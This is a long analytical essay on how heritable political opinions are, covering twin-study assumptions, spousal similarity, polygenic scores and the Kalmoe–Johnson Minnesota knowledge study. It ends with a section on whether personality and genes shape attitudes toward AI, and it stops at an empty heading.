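Spouses tend to have similar political views. In the Virginia survey, the correlation between spouses was 0.65 for the conservatism index and 0.39 for attitudes to nuclear power, compared with 0.23 for height and almost zero for extraversion.

Agreement between spouses can affect their children's genes if people choose partners who already agree with them, but not if couples become more alike after they marry. Hatemi and colleagues found that spouses didn't become more similar in most political attitudes over the course of a marriage. *Dyadic Dynamic in Generalized Political Attitudes* (2026) studied three broad outlooks, including authoritarianism and a tendency to believe in conspiracies, and found that couples were alike from the start and stayed about as alike. Both findings suggest that people choose partners with similar views,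 though couples may also meet through a church or workplace where most people think alike for reasons unrelated to genes.

Alford and colleagues estimated the size of the error by adjusting for how far twins' parents agreed. The adjustment raised the estimated heritability of the conservatism index from 43% to 53% and lowered the estimate for shared environment from 22% to 11%. But they had answers from both parents for only 304 pairs of twins. The standard error of the new heritability estimate is about 18 percentage points, so the increase could easily be due to chance.

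In 1986, Martin's team tried to deal with the problem by adding data on spouses' attitudes to their model, according to *Missing compared to what?*, a review of research on genes and culture. Three years later, Eaves and colleagues wrote that the apparent effect of culture might turn out to be a genetic consequence of how people choose their partners.

Adoption studies suggest that upbringing has some effect on political outlook, even if twin studies exaggerate it. Edwards and colleagues cite research in which parents passed on some of their political values to adopted children, who don't share their genes.

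### Who takes part in twin studies

The twins in these studies are not a random sample of the public. In the Virginia survey, about 70% of the twins who received the questionnaire returned it, but only 45% of their relatives did. Women were overrepresented, with 1,982 pairs of identical twin sisters and 814 pairs of identical twin brothers. If the heritability of views on nuclear power really is much lower among women, the mix of men and women affects the overall estimate.

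Volunteers may also differ in ways that are harder to correct for. Twins who get on well are probably more likely to take part together, which could raise the correlations for both identical and fraternal twins. If both rose equally, the heritability estimate would be unaffected, but the effect of upbringing would look too large. People who return long questionnaires may give more careful answers than the general public, which would reduce measurement error and make their opinions look more heritable.

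Genetic effects also appear in more representative samples. *On the genetic and environmental sources of social and political participation* used German twins from two age groups who were representative of families with more than one child. Genes accounted for up to almost half of the differences in political participation and interest in politics. Participation and interest are not opinions, but these results suggest that genetic influence on politics is not just a result of who volunteers for twin studies.

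Kandler, Instinske and Bell (2025), in *Sources of Differences in Right-Wing Authoritarianism and Social Dominance Orientation*, studied attitudes in a similar way in 1,440 German families, including parents and other siblings as well as twins. The twins were in three age groups, averaging about 15, 21 and 27 years old. With this sample, the researchers could address several of the objections in one study and check whether genes matter more as people grow up.

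All these samples come from rich democracies, and even a perfectly representative German sample wouldn't show how heritable political opinions are in India.

### Evidence from DNA

Twin studies infer genetic influence without looking at anyone's genes. Researchers can now also search for it directly with genome-wide association studies, which test DNA variants one by one to see whether people who carry them tend to hold different opinions. *Genetic influences on political ideologies* included one such study and concluded that thousands of variants with very small effects probably influence ideology, so finding them will take extremely large samples.

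If 1,000 genetic variants together explained 40% of the differences in ideology, with equal effects, each would explain 0.04% and have a correlation of 0.02 with people's views. Because researchers test about a million variants, they usually require a result about 5.5 standard errors from zero to rule out chance. They would need about 75,000 people to have a 50% chance of detecting any given variant. The failure to find individual genes for ideology in smaller samples is therefore weak evidence against the twin studies.

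Researchers can add up the estimated effects of many genetic variants to calculate a polygenic score, even when individual variants are hard to identify. Someone's score for educational attainment, for example, predicts how long they will stay in education, though not very accurately.

These scores are most informative within families. Parents with high scores may live in different places and raise their children differently from parents with low scores, so a correlation between scores and opinions could come from upbringing. But which of a parent's genes a child inherits is random. If people with higher scores than their parents' scores would predict also hold different opinions, upbringing can't be the reason. This argument doesn't depend on whether identical twins are treated alike.

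Edwards and colleagues studied more than 300 biological and adoptive families in the United States. They combined four measures, including authoritarianism and views on economic policy, into one scale of how left-wing a person was. After allowing for the parents' polygenic scores, people whose own polygenic score for education was one standard deviation higher were 0.19 standard deviations further to the left. Earlier research by Ahlskog, which compared siblings, also linked the same kind of polygenic score to more socially liberal views.

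The score explains only about 3.5% of the differences in political outlook, far less than the 40% estimated from twin studies, partly because it was designed to predict education and does even that imprecisely. The study is therefore better evidence that genes influence political views than of how much they do.

The results could also be exaggerated. In a similar analysis based on a score for cognitive performance, the researchers estimated only a 40% chance of detecting a moderate effect after controlling for the parents' scores. They warn that statistically significant estimates from this kind of analysis are likely to be too large.

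Genes may influence attitudes partly through schooling. When Edwards and colleagues adjusted for people's education and income, the link with the education score fell from 0.19 to 0.12, which could be chance. If someone's genes make them more likely to go to university, and university then makes them more liberal, twin studies would count that change as genetic, even though it came from their experiences at university.

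### Why a heritable opinion can still change

An opinion can be heritable without being fixed at birth. Nuclear power has existed for only a few generations, which is too short a time for a gene for opposing it to have evolved. Hatemi and colleagues suggest that genes instead influence more basic reactions, such as sensitivity to threats, which then affect opinions on whatever issues people face. Genes might also influence attitudes through personality, though *Political Attitudes Develop Independently of Personality Traits* reports that most links between personality and political attitudes are small or absent.

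People also seek out experiences that suit them. Someone who inherits a tendency to worry might read more about accidents at power stations and come to oppose nuclear power as a result. A twin study would count that as genetic influence too. But if a newspaper corrected the stories, the person could still change their mind.

Average opinion in a country can also change a lot on an issue where attitudes are highly heritable. Twin studies estimate heritability from correlations, which stay the same if everyone's views shift by the same amount. So the swings in American opinion on nuclear power don't contradict the twin studies, and the jump in concern about AI in 2023 doesn't rule out that such concern is heritable.

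Heritability can also change while genes have the same effect as before. Suppose that 26 units of variance come from genes and 74 from everything else. If people's experiences became more alike, perhaps because they all followed the same news, the 74 units might fall to 37. Heritability would then rise from 26% to 26/63, or 41%. A high heritability can therefore be a sign that people have had similar experiences.

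*Genetic and environmental influences on the stability of political attitudes* (Rasmussen, Weinschenk and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence on change in individuals. It surveyed 2,471 twins three times over ten years and estimated how left- or right-wing each person was and how that changed. If genes caused people to drift in a particular direction, identical twins should have changed in more similar ways than fraternal twins.

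Researchers who tracked twins' views over time found that genes and environment both helped to keep views on social and economic issues stable, but that only environment explained how those views changed. Influences that twins shared changed their views on both kinds of issue, while their separate experiences changed only their economic views. Twins who had lived apart for years could still share influences such as relatives, a home region or the national mood.

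Change is harder to measure than a person's average position, because errors in each survey make people appear to have changed their views. Studies could therefore have missed a small genetic influence on change. Major events might also alter how much genes matter. *Political Attitude and Fertility* gives job loss and divorce as examples but describes the balance between genes and environment as fairly stable in the long run.

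More heritable opinions may still be harder to change. In *Attitude heritability, attitude change and physiological responsivity* (Tesser, Whitaker and colleagues, 1998), people wrote essays arguing against their own views, and those who argued against a more heritable attitude changed their minds less than those who argued against a less heritable one. But only 34 people took part, and the more heritable attitudes may have been the ones they cared about most, such as those on religion or the death penalty.

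## Whether knowledge or education makes opinions more heritable

Kalmoe and Johnson studied 577 pairs of same-sex twins from Minnesota, aged 52 to 61, and found that conservatism was much more heritable among well-informed people. Their study is the most direct evidence on the part of the claim that exempts the highly educated, although it measured political knowledge, not education.

Kalmoe told Dolan that he wanted to reconcile twin studies, which seemed to imply that everyone is ideological, with his own survey research, which suggested that only an informed minority is. He had co-written a 2008 conference paper on why twin studies are problematic for studying ideology.

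### The Minnesota twins

In 2009 the twins answered five factual questions about American politics: who decides whether a law is constitutional, who nominates federal judges, which party is more conservative, how large a majority Congress needs to override a veto, and what the main duty of Congress is. They also completed a 27-item Wilson–Patterson index. Kalmoe and Johnson compared pairs in which both twins got all five questions right with pairs in which neither twin did.

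| Pairs | Share of all pairs | Heritability of the index | Heritability of single items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both twins got full marks | 21% | 74% | 40% |
| Neither twin got full marks | 47% | 32% | 15% |

The 32% is from the body of the article, but the abstract gives 29%. For the whole sample, the body gives 59% and the abstract 57%. These differences are too small to affect the argument.

The abstract is a little misleading in describing the two groups as the most informed fifth of the public and the public's bottom half. About 37% of all the twins got full marks, including one twin in each of the remaining 32% of pairs, and someone with four correct answers out of five could be in the "bottom half". Arceneaux, Johnson and Maes (2012) studied the same survey in *The genetic basis of political sophistication* and found that the average twin got about three and a half answers right. They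 also note that the twins were more educated than Americans in general, and that most were white and lived in suburbs.

Kalmoe and Johnson suggest the difference arises because knowledge lets people connect their inherited leanings to specific positions. For example, identical twins might both inherit a strong liking for order. If both follow politics, they learn that people like them usually favour the death penalty, more military spending and lower taxes, and they give the same answers on all three. If neither follows politics, both may still favour the death penalty, because it is easy to connect with order. But their answers on taxes may differ, because a liking for order doesn't obviously lead to a view on them.

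The study found similar patterns in whether people called themselves liberal or conservative and in how consistent their opinions were, although the difference was clearest for the index.

### How much could be chance

The group with full marks contained about 121 pairs, perhaps 46 of them fraternal, which is very few for a twin study. If upbringing had no effect in this group, a heritability of 74% would mean a correlation of 0.74 for identical twins and 0.37 for fraternal twins. The standard errors of these correlations would be about 0.05 and 0.13. Heritability would then have a standard error of about 28 percentage points, so the true figure could be as low as 20%.

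For the roughly 270 pairs in which neither twin got full marks, the standard error is about 22 points. The 42-point gap between the two groups therefore has a standard error of about 36 points. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in four.

This calculation is stricter than the ones twin researchers usually make. If they assume that upbringing has no effect, heritability equals the correlation between identical twins, and fraternal twins add little to the estimate. The estimates of 74% and 32% would then have standard errors of only about 5 and 7 points, and chance could hardly explain the gap.

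Identical twins probably have more similar opinions when both are well informed, but it is much less certain that genes are the reason. Upbringing accounted for 22% of the differences in general conservatism in the Virginia survey, so it is risky to assume that upbringing has no effect. Well-informed twins might also have had parents who talked about politics at home and passed on their views.

Kalmoe and Johnson estimated a heritability of 0% among less knowledgeable men, but the group was too small for this to be strong evidence that these men's leanings had no influence on their answers. Fewer than 40% of the pairs in the survey were men, so this group probably had only about 100 pairs and a standard error of nearly 40 points. The estimate is compatible with the 32% for the whole less informed group, or with a much higher figure.

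Nobody can fully check the original calculations, because Johnson died while the article was under revision and Kalmoe couldn't find the files for the main analysis among Johnson's papers. The survey data are public, so other researchers could redo the analysis, but no one seems to have published a reanalysis or repeated the study with different twins.

### What low heritability among the less informed means

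Measurement error could explain part of the gap, because less knowledgeable people give less steady answers. Freeder and colleagues report correlations over time of 0.52 for the least knowledgeable fifth of an American panel and 0.86 for the most knowledgeable fifth. If we use these as rough reliabilities, the heritability of people's underlying conservatism would be 62% (0.32 / 0.52) in the less informed group and 86% (0.74 / 0.86) in the well-informed one, which narrows the gap from 42 points to 24.

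These corrections are rough. The panel interviews covered economic policy, and some panel members really changed their minds between interviews. This "error" may also not be entirely separate from what Kalmoe and Johnson propose. An index is more reliable when people's answers to its items go together. If 27 items have an average correlation of 0.05, the reliability of their average is about 0.59. With an average correlation of 0.20, it is about 0.87. So if people learn which positions go together as they gain knowledge, the index will become both more reliable and more heritable.

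On single items, heritability was still 25 points higher in the well-informed group, and averaging across items can't explain that difference. Careless answers and misread questions could explain some of it, if knowledgeable people are also more careful with surveys.

Some evidence suggests that knowledge organises people's opinions less than the theory predicts. Arceneaux and colleagues measured how consistently liberal or conservative each twin's answers were across issues such as abortion, taxes and torture. Consistency correlated only weakly with political knowledge (0.19) and education (0.18). But they calculated consistency from how much a person's answers varied, so someone who answered "uncertain" to every question would have counted as perfectly consistent. If less knowledgeable people chose "uncertain" more often, the real correlation between knowledge and consistency is stronger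 than 0.19.

None of this shows that less knowledgeable people answer at random. A heritability of 15% for a single item means that identical twins' answers have a correlation of at least 0.15. If guessers are spread randomly across pairs and everyone else agrees with their twin, up to 61% of people could be guessing. But differences in the twins' experiences could produce the same correlation without any guessing. To distinguish guessing from the effects of experience, researchers would need to question the same twins several times and see whether the less informed ones kept their answers.

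### Whether knowledge is the cause

People with full marks may also differ from everyone else in traits such as intelligence, interest in politics and patience with questionnaires, and any of these could make their answers more heritable. Political knowledge is itself partly heritable, so it isn't purely an environmental influence. Arceneaux and colleagues made these estimates from 596 pairs in the Minnesota survey.

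| Measure | Correlation, identical twins | Correlation, fraternal twins | Heritability | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 0.77 | 0.38 | 76% | 70–80% |
| Political knowledge | 0.62 | 0.35 | 63% | 55–70% |
| Interest in politics | 0.49 | 0.23 | 48% | 38–57% |
| Consistency of opinions | 0.29 | 0.05 | 26% | 15–36% |

The intervals are narrow because the researchers assumed that upbringing has no effect. When they allowed for upbringing, the intervals widened to 28–70% for knowledge and 5–57% for interest. They found almost no sign that upbringing mattered, but with this number of twins they could easily have missed a moderate effect.

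Such figures depend heavily on the sample, as the results for education show. In the Virginia survey, heritability accounted for 40% of the variation in education and upbringing for another 46%. The Minnesota twins were all born between 1947 and 1956, and part of the difference between the two studies may be that more families of their generation could afford university, so upbringing would explain less of the variation.

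An experiment would be the best way to test whether knowledge makes opinions more heritable. Researchers could teach a random half of a large group of twin pairs where the parties stand on each issue, and see whether identical twins' answers became more alike than fraternal twins' did. Freeder and colleagues found that knowing the parties' positions predicts stable opinions much better than general knowledge does. The quiz in the Minnesota survey had only one question about the parties' positions, which asked which party is more conservative. If Kalmoe and Johnson are right about the mechanism, a quiz focused on party positions should show a bigger gap in heritability between high and low scorers than theirs did.

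### From "informed" to "educated"

The finding became less precise as people retold it. Dolan wrote that the study had 577 individuals, when it had 577 pairs. Dolan also quoted Kalmoe saying that genes "accounted for 74% of their political views", but the 74% refers to differences between people. In June 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen posted the result on Marginal Revolution, crediting the journalist Matt Yglesias for the reference. Cowen quoted the abstract, which refers to the "most informed fifth", but his own comment was about being educated.

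Kalmoe and Johnson found more genetic influence on opinions among knowledgeable people. This is the opposite of the claim that educated people are an exception to inheritance. It contradicts the idea that knowledge helps people form opinions independently of their inherited dispositions, and supports the idea that knowledge helps people express those dispositions.

Replacing knowledge with education also matters, because the two were only moderately correlated in the Minnesota survey, at 0.45. If both follow a bell curve, only about 41% of the most educated fifth would also be in the most knowledgeable fifth. Many people without degrees can answer questions that many graduates can't, such as who nominates federal judges.

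A gap in heritability between knowledge groups would therefore be much smaller between educational groups. Suppose that heritability really is 74% for people with full marks and 32% for everyone else. If knowledge and education have a correlation of 0.45, about 51% of the more educated half would get full marks, compared with 23% of the less educated half. Average heritability would then be roughly 53% in the more educated half and 42% in the less educated half, so the gap would shrink from 42 points to about 12.

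Using the simple twin formulas, researchers would need well over 20,000 pairs to have a good chance of detecting that difference. The largest collection of twin studies on ideology has about 12,000, so even if education did make opinions more heritable in this way, existing studies would probably be too small to show it.

### Whether schooling produces political knowledge

Cowen's version could still be right if schooling gives people their knowledge. Graduates know more about politics on average, but they may have known more before university because of their genes or families.

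In *The Effect of Education on Political Knowledge*, Weinschenk and Dawes (2019) compared identical twins with different amounts of schooling to test whether education increases political knowledge. Because identical twins share their genes and upbringing, neither can explain why one twin knows more than the other. Among people in general, those with more schooling knew more about politics. Within pairs of identical twins, the difference was much smaller and could have been due to chance.

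This method tends to underestimate the effect of schooling, because identical twins usually have similar amounts of it, so small reporting errors make up a larger share of the difference between them. If people report their schooling with a reliability of 0.92, the median for factual questions in the General Social Survey, and the correlation between identical twins' schooling is 0.77, as in Minnesota, the reliability of the difference between two twins is (0.92 − 0.77) / (1 − 0.77), or about 0.65. Misreporting alone would then make the effect of schooling look about a third smaller than it is. A statistically insignificant result therefore doesn't show that schooling teaches people nothing about politics.

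Other studies have reached different conclusions. According to Weinschenk and Dawes, the political scientist Benjamin Highton followed Americans from the age of 18 into middle age and found that those who later went to university already knew more about politics at 18. Another American study found no separate effect of education after it allowed for intelligence, as rated by interviewers. In Denmark, however, education still predicted political knowledge after researchers allowed for both intelligence and personality.

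The genetic evidence fits Highton's view better. Arceneaux and colleagues estimated that genetic influences common to all four traits in their study accounted for 46% of the variance in education and 50% of the variance in political knowledge. These influences alone would produce a correlation of √(0.46 × 0.50), or about 0.48, between the two. The actual correlation was 0.45, so common genetic influences could explain practically all of the link. But this estimate also assumes that upbringing has no effect, so some of what it counts as genetic may come from the family.

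Sending more people to university probably would not make the public's opinions more heritable, even if knowledge does. Civics lessons or a habit of following the news might have a larger effect.

Schooling may also change people's opinions instead of just helping them express the leanings they already have. In *It Matters What and Where We Measure*, Ahlskog describes a Danish twin comparison in which more education made people more conservative on economic issues but not on social ones. Petrova (2026) reports in *How a twin study untangled the surprising roots of authoritarian political beliefs* that people with more schooling tend to have less authoritarian attitudes, and that genes and upbringing explain most of this link, though schooling itself may explain some. If one twin goes to university and changes their mind as a result, the twins become less alike, which would make opinions look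 less heritable.

### The same idea in other settings

The idea that genes have more influence in favourable conditions, which political scientists call an enriched environment, comes partly from research on intelligence. Some studies have found that the heritability of intelligence is higher among children from better-off families. But a good environment might instead make up for unfavourable genes, which would make heritability lower among people in that environment.

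The largest test in politics is Jungkunz and Marx (2025), *Parental income moderates the influence of genetic dispositions on political interest*, which used interviews with 2,623 pairs of German twins under 18 to study their interest in politics. It compared families with incomes one standard deviation below the average to those one standard deviation above.

| Source of differences in political interest | Lower-income families | Higher-income families |
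|---|---|---|
| Genes | 23% | 51% |
| Shared environment | 24% | 4% |
| Unshared environment | 53% | 45% |

This supports the idea of an enriched environment. It also shows why low heritability is poor evidence of random answers. Heritability was 28 percentage points lower in the poorer families, but the share due to unshared environment, which would include guessing, was only 8 points higher. Most of the difference was in shared environment, so influences that twins had in common mattered more for the poorer teenagers. Such influences could also matter more for the opinions of less knowledgeable adults.

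Even with this many twins, the evidence that income changes the influence of genes isn't overwhelming, since chance would produce a result this strong about 3% of the time. Kalmoe and Johnson compared two groups with fewer than 400 pairs between them. According to Jungkunz and Marx's supplementary material, such studies need 524 pairs of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a heritability of 30% when shared environment accounts for 10%. The less informed Minnesota group had about a quarter of that total.

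van Ditmars and Ksiazkiewicz (2024), in *The gender gap in political interest*, applied the same idea to German boys and girls. The heritability of interest in politics was fairly high and stable among boys but not among girls. They suggest that girls get less encouragement to be interested in politics, so their genetic differences show less. This isn't independent support, because the twins came from the same German survey that Jungkunz and Marx used.

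In a Danish survey of 2,071 twins, Hebbelstrup Rye Rasmussen, Weinschenk and colleagues (2023, *Parental Transmission and the Importance of the (Noncausal) Effects of Education*) found that genes had less influence on political engagement in more political families. They think that such families get children involved whether or not the children are naturally inclined to be. If knowledge makes inherited leanings show, we might instead expect genes to have more influence in homes with a lot of political talk.

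The results could all be right, since being interested in politics is different from holding particular opinions. A political family might get all its children interested and teach each of them which side suits their temperament. That would lower the heritability of interest and raise the heritability of opinions. But this is speculation, and the studies of teenagers' interest are no substitute for a replication of the Minnesota result.

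Favourable conditions may also change the direction of a genetic effect. *Class background influences whether genetic predisposition for intelligence drives you left or right* (Petrova, 2026) describes a study by Ahlskog of Swedish fraternal twins born between 1943 and 1958. Ahlskog calculated each twin's polygenic score for cognitive performance and compared it with their answers to 12 questions on subjects such as tax and welfare. As in other comparisons within families, upbringing can't explain the link between scores and opinions.

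On average, the score had almost no effect on economic views. But among twins from poorer families, those with higher scores were further to the left, while among twins from affluent families, those with higher scores were further to the right. The pattern remained after Ahlskog allowed for the twins' own education and income as adults. On social issues, higher scores went with less conservative views whatever the family's background.

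Ahlskog's explanation is that people who find complicated policies easier to analyse are better at working out which ones benefit their class. If so, these opinions are both inherited and reasoned, because genes affect them through people's ability to reason. Neither reading of the claim allows for that. Alternatively, quick learners may be better at picking up what people from their background are supposed to believe, which would fit the expression reading and require much less reasoning. The Swedish twins grew up when class dominated politics and labour movements were strong, so they had plenty of opportunity to learn what was expected of them.

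## Whether inherited traits shape opinions about AI

Genes may influence how people feel about AI, but the only direct evidence comes from one small study in Beijing. Tan, He and colleagues (2025) compared 98 pairs of identical twins with 64 pairs of fraternal twins, all aged 25 to 35, in *Born to Fear the Machine?*, which they describe as the first twin study of negative attitudes to AI. They didn't compare twins by education or political knowledge, so the study can't show whether opinions about AI are more heritable among informed people.

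### The Beijing twins

The twins read a definition of AI agents, looked at pictures of robots and voice assistants, and rated statements on a seven-point scale. The researchers estimated the heritability of four attitudes.

| Attitude | Example | Heritability if upbringing has no effect (95% interval) | Interval if upbringing may have an effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal fear of robots | "Robots scare me" | 27% (10–43%) | 0–43% |
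| Worry about robots in society | Robots may make people lazier | 32% (15–47%) | 0–47% |
| Anxiety about losing control of AI | AI may lead to robots acting on their own | 28% (9–46%) | 0–46% |
| Affinity with robots | Feeling relaxed with a robot at home | 49% (33–61%) | 4–61% |

The third attitude is the closest to AI risk, since it covers worries about malfunctions, misuse and systems that escape human oversight.

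The main heritability estimates assume that upbringing has no effect. Without that assumption, the intervals for three of the four estimates reach zero. For personal fear of robots, a model that included upbringing but not genes fit the answers almost exactly as well as one that included genes but not upbringing. Removing genes from the full model, which included both, didn't significantly worsen the fit for any of the four attitudes, though the change was close to significant for affinity.

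The published twin correlations also make the evidence look stronger than it is. They appear to be calculated for the average of each pair's two scores, which gives a higher figure than the ordinary correlation between one twin and the other. Converting each published correlation R to an ordinary one, using R / (2 − R), lowers the figures for personal fear of robots from 0.42 to 0.27 for identical twins and from 0.30 to 0.18 for fraternal twins. The published significance levels match a calculation that counts 324 separate people instead of 162 pairs. With both problems corrected, identical twins were significantly more alike than fraternal twins only in their affinity with robots.

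The evidence that twins resembled each other at all is much clearer. A model in which twins had nothing relevant in common fit significantly worse for all four attitudes, so the answers can't all have been random.

The twins don't seem to have inherited a general dislike of AI. If they had, people who scored high on one negative attitude should have scored high on the others, but personal fear of robots was almost unrelated to anxiety about losing control of AI (correlation 0.03). People who worried more about robots in society also felt slightly more affinity with robots (0.17). A habit of agreeing with statements, which might itself be partly heritable, could explain that.

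Identical twins weren't significantly more alike than fraternal twins in three other anxieties, which were about losing jobs to AI, about humanoid robots and about learning to use AI. The researchers didn't estimate heritability for these. After conversion, the correlations for job anxiety are only about 0.14 for identical twins and 0.09 for fraternal twins. With so few pairs, the study could easily have missed a moderate genetic influence.

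But low resemblance between twins doesn't mean that job anxiety is random. People answered the different statements about jobs very consistently, with an internal reliability of 0.91, though some may have repeated their first answer. The twins most likely differed because they had different jobs and different experiences of AI at work.

### Personality and views on AI

Personality research provides indirect evidence from more people and countries. Psychologists usually describe personality with five broad traits: openness (curiosity and imagination), conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness (warmth and cooperation) and neuroticism (a tendency to worry).

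Stein and colleagues measured these traits in 298 American adults, using the same 12 statements about AI that they gave to German students. Before collecting the data, they predicted that eleven characteristics would correlate with views on AI, including age, gender and three "dark" traits such as narcissism. Only three predictions were correct. Agreeable people were more positive about AI (a correlation of 0.22), while older people (−0.12) and those inclined to believe in conspiracies (−0.22) were more negative.

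Studies elsewhere found different patterns. *GAAIS-J* reports results from Japan on generative AI, and *The relationship between medical students' attitudes toward artificial intelligence and their personality* covers 253 students in China. The largest collection of evidence is a meta-analysis, *Personality, culture, and AI writing tool acceptance* (Li, 2026), which pools 44 samples with 14,594 university students. The table gives each trait's correlation with positive views of AI or, in the last column, with acceptance of AI writing tools.

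| Trait | US adults | Japan | Chinese medical students | 44 student samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.08 | 0.30 | −0.21 | 0.24 |
| Extraversion | 0.04 | 0.09 | −0.03 | 0.18 |
| Agreeableness | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Neuroticism | −0.07 | −0.17 | −0.04 | −0.22 |

Agreeableness has the most consistent correlations with opinions about AI, and the correlations for openness are also all in the same direction. Li's meta-analysis is less useful here than its size suggests, because a student can like a writing tool and still fear what AI will do to society. Li also identifies the 44 studies in the tables only by code numbers, which makes them hard to check.

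The Chinese medical students' *negative* attitudes are harder to explain. Students who were more neurotic seemed to have fewer negative attitudes (−0.26), and those who were more agreeable seemed to have more (0.33), the reverse of what the Japanese study found. The scoring may explain this, because some questionnaires reverse the negative statements so that a high score means a more favourable view. If this one did, the conflict would disappear.

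Two comparisons of British and Arab adults suggest that neuroticism, a tendency to worry, is linked to more negative views of AI in both cultures. *How personality and culture relate to our perceptions of artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes a survey of 281 people from each group, in which more neurotic people in both thought AI was worse for their well-being. Agreeableness was linked to positive views only among the British, and extraversion and conscientiousness only among the Arabs. *On the role of personality in attitudes toward AI* (2025) also linked neuroticism to greater fear of AI, but found that agreeable people were more favourable in both cultures. It concludes that personality mattered less than expected.

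These differences make it harder to argue that a trait leads directly to an opinion. If conscientiousness is associated with liking AI in one country but not in another, people may be learning locally what AI means for someone like them. That resembles the expression reading of the claim, in which a leaning needs some knowledge before it becomes an opinion. However, translated questionnaires and different samples could also produce the differences.

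Few personality studies ask about AI catastrophe. *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research* (Hedrih, 2026) describes one by Guingrich and Graziano, who surveyed 402 American adults in June 2023. Most disagreed with the statement "I worry that AI will take over the world". Agreeable people were more positive about AI's large-scale impact, and neurotic or lonely people were more negative. Half the participants had just spent at least ten minutes using a chatbot, which might have affected their answers.

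### How heritable the traits are

Genes can influence opinions about AI through these traits only if the traits are heritable. A Macmillan psychology textbook gives a heritability of about 50% for some personality traits in some populations.

Estimates for moral outlook vary more. PsyPost's *Twin study uncovers heritable roots of moral thinking* describes Bates's research on Australian twins. Heritability was 58% for the belief that we should help everyone equally, without favouring our own group, and 42% for willingness to harm some people for a greater good. Among twins in Beijing, respect for authority was 23% heritable, but pairs showed almost no resemblance in how much they cared about harm or fairness. The Beijing sample was much smaller, so those differences may be due to chance.

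Trust and risk-taking look less heritable, at least in experiments with real money. The economist David Cesarini and colleagues had Swedish and American twins play a game in which one player sends money to another, who can return some of it. In 2008 they estimated that genes explained 10% to 20% of the differences in how much people sent. A year later they estimated that genes explained about 20% of the differences in Swedish twins' choices between safe and risky options. One decision in a game is a noisy measure of a trait, so the underlying tendencies are probably more heritable than these estimates.

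Attitudes to risk may influence opinions about AI in particular. PsyPost's *Women perceive AI as riskier than men do, study finds* covers research by Borwein, Magistro and colleagues on whether women's greater scepticism about AI is related to their attitudes to risk-taking and their exposure to risk.

### How much influence a trait can pass on

Suppose that a trait has a correlation of 0.20 with attitudes to AI and is 45% heritable. Squaring the correlation gives 0.04, so the trait accounts for 4% of the variance in attitudes. If the trait affects attitudes in the same way whether it came from genes or experience, 45% of that 4% is genetic:

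0.20² × 0.45 = 0.018, or about 2%

The same calculation with real correlations also gives small numbers. It assumes a heritability of roughly 50% for the personality traits and uses the Beijing estimates for the other two. Victim sensitivity is how strongly people react to being treated unfairly.

| Trait | Attitude | Correlation | Heritability of the trait | Variance in the attitude explained this way |
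|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | General view of AI, US | 0.22 | 50% | 2.4% |
| Neuroticism | General view of AI, US | −0.07 | 50% | 0.2% |
| Openness | Acceptance of AI writing tools | 0.31 | 50% | 4.8% |
| Victim sensitivity | Personal fear of robots | 0.15 | 44% | 1.0% |
| Respect for authority | Anxiety about losing control of AI | 0.23 | 23% | 1.2% |

Several traits together could explain more than one alone. Ten traits that each contributed 1.8% would explain 18% in total if they were unrelated, but real traits overlap. For example, agreeable people tend to be less neurotic (the correlation was −0.53 in the American sample), so adding the contributions of those two traits would count some of the same influence twice.

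Stein and colleagues provide a better guide because they put all eleven characteristics into one model, which explained 14% of the variance in attitudes to AI. In a sample of this size, eleven unrelated predictors would explain nearly 4% by chance, and adjusting for this leaves about 11%. If 45% of that is genetic, genetic differences in these characteristics would account for about 5% of the variance in attitudes.

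Correcting for measurement error would raise these figures. Suppose the measures of the trait and the attitude in the first example each have a reliability of 0.80. The squared correlation between the real trait and the real attitude is then 0.04 / (0.80 × 0.80), or about 0.06, and the heritability of the real trait is 0.45 / 0.80, or about 56%. The share explained rises from 1.8% to 3.5%. A similar correction would raise the 5% to about 10%.

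That is still well below the 26% for views on nuclear power, or the 27% to 49% in Beijing. The direct estimates may be too high, especially those from Beijing. Genes may also affect views on AI in ways that personality questionnaires don't capture.

One such way is through the technology people choose to use. *Gene-environment correlations and genetic confounding* puts the heritability of general media use at 49%. *Personalized Media* (Ayorech, von Stumm and colleagues, 2017) found substantial heritability for British 16-year-olds' gaming, Facebook use and time on websites. If AI use is similar, some people may inherit a tendency to try chatbots and then come to like AI because the chatbots help them.

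### Why the trait may not be the cause

This arithmetic assumes that the trait affects the opinion. The two could also be correlated because the same genes influence each separately, because some families encourage both, or because a person's mood on the day affects both answers.

In *Correlation not Causation* (2012), Verhulst, Eaves and Hatemi tested whether personality shapes political attitudes. If it does, any gene or experience that changes someone's personality should also change their attitudes. So when one identical twin is more anxious than the other, their attitudes should differ too. But if personality and attitudes are correlated only because the same genes influence both, differences in anxiety within identical pairs should not predict differences in attitudes. The researchers concluded that the same genes influenced both, which explained the correlation, and that personality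 didn't cause the attitudes.

In 2016 they published a correction because they had read the attitude scores backwards in part of the paper. They had reported that people high in "psychoticism", a trait that includes being tough-minded and impulsive, were more conservative, when in fact they were more liberal. The results for neuroticism were also reversed. The main conclusion still held, because the test depends on how much of a correlation comes from genes and how much from experience, and reversing the scores doesn't change that.

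The Beijing study allows a rough version of this test. Genes accounted for about 74% of the correlation between victim sensitivity and personal fear of robots. Victim sensitivity was 44% heritable, so if it caused the fear, genes should have accounted for only about 44% of the correlation. The difference is weak evidence that some genes affect both. If victim sensitivity caused the fear, the parts of each that came from unshared environment should also have had a correlation of about 0.12. The estimate was 0.06, with an interval from −0.12 to 0.24, so the data fit either explanation.

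Genes accounted for about half of the correlation between respect for authority and anxiety about losing control of AI. If one caused the other, the expected share would be about a quarter, but the uncertainty intervals are again too wide to tell whether the link is causal.

If common genes are responsible, the calculation should use the genetic correlation instead of the earlier formula. This correlation measures how far the same genes affect both the trait and the attitude, and it was 0.30 for the first pair and 0.46 for the second. Squaring these and multiplying by the heritability of each attitude gives 2.4% of the variance in fear of robots and 5.9% of the variance in anxiety about losing control. Either way, most of the estimated genetic influence on these attitudes is unrelated to the two traits.

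Tan and colleagues suggest that people evolved to be wary of outsiders and that some react to AI as if it were one. They accept that they can't tell whether the genes they detected affect views of AI in particular or make people more negative about everything. The second possibility needs fewer assumptions, but it doesn't explain why the negative attitudes they measured were so weakly correlated.

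### A larger twin study

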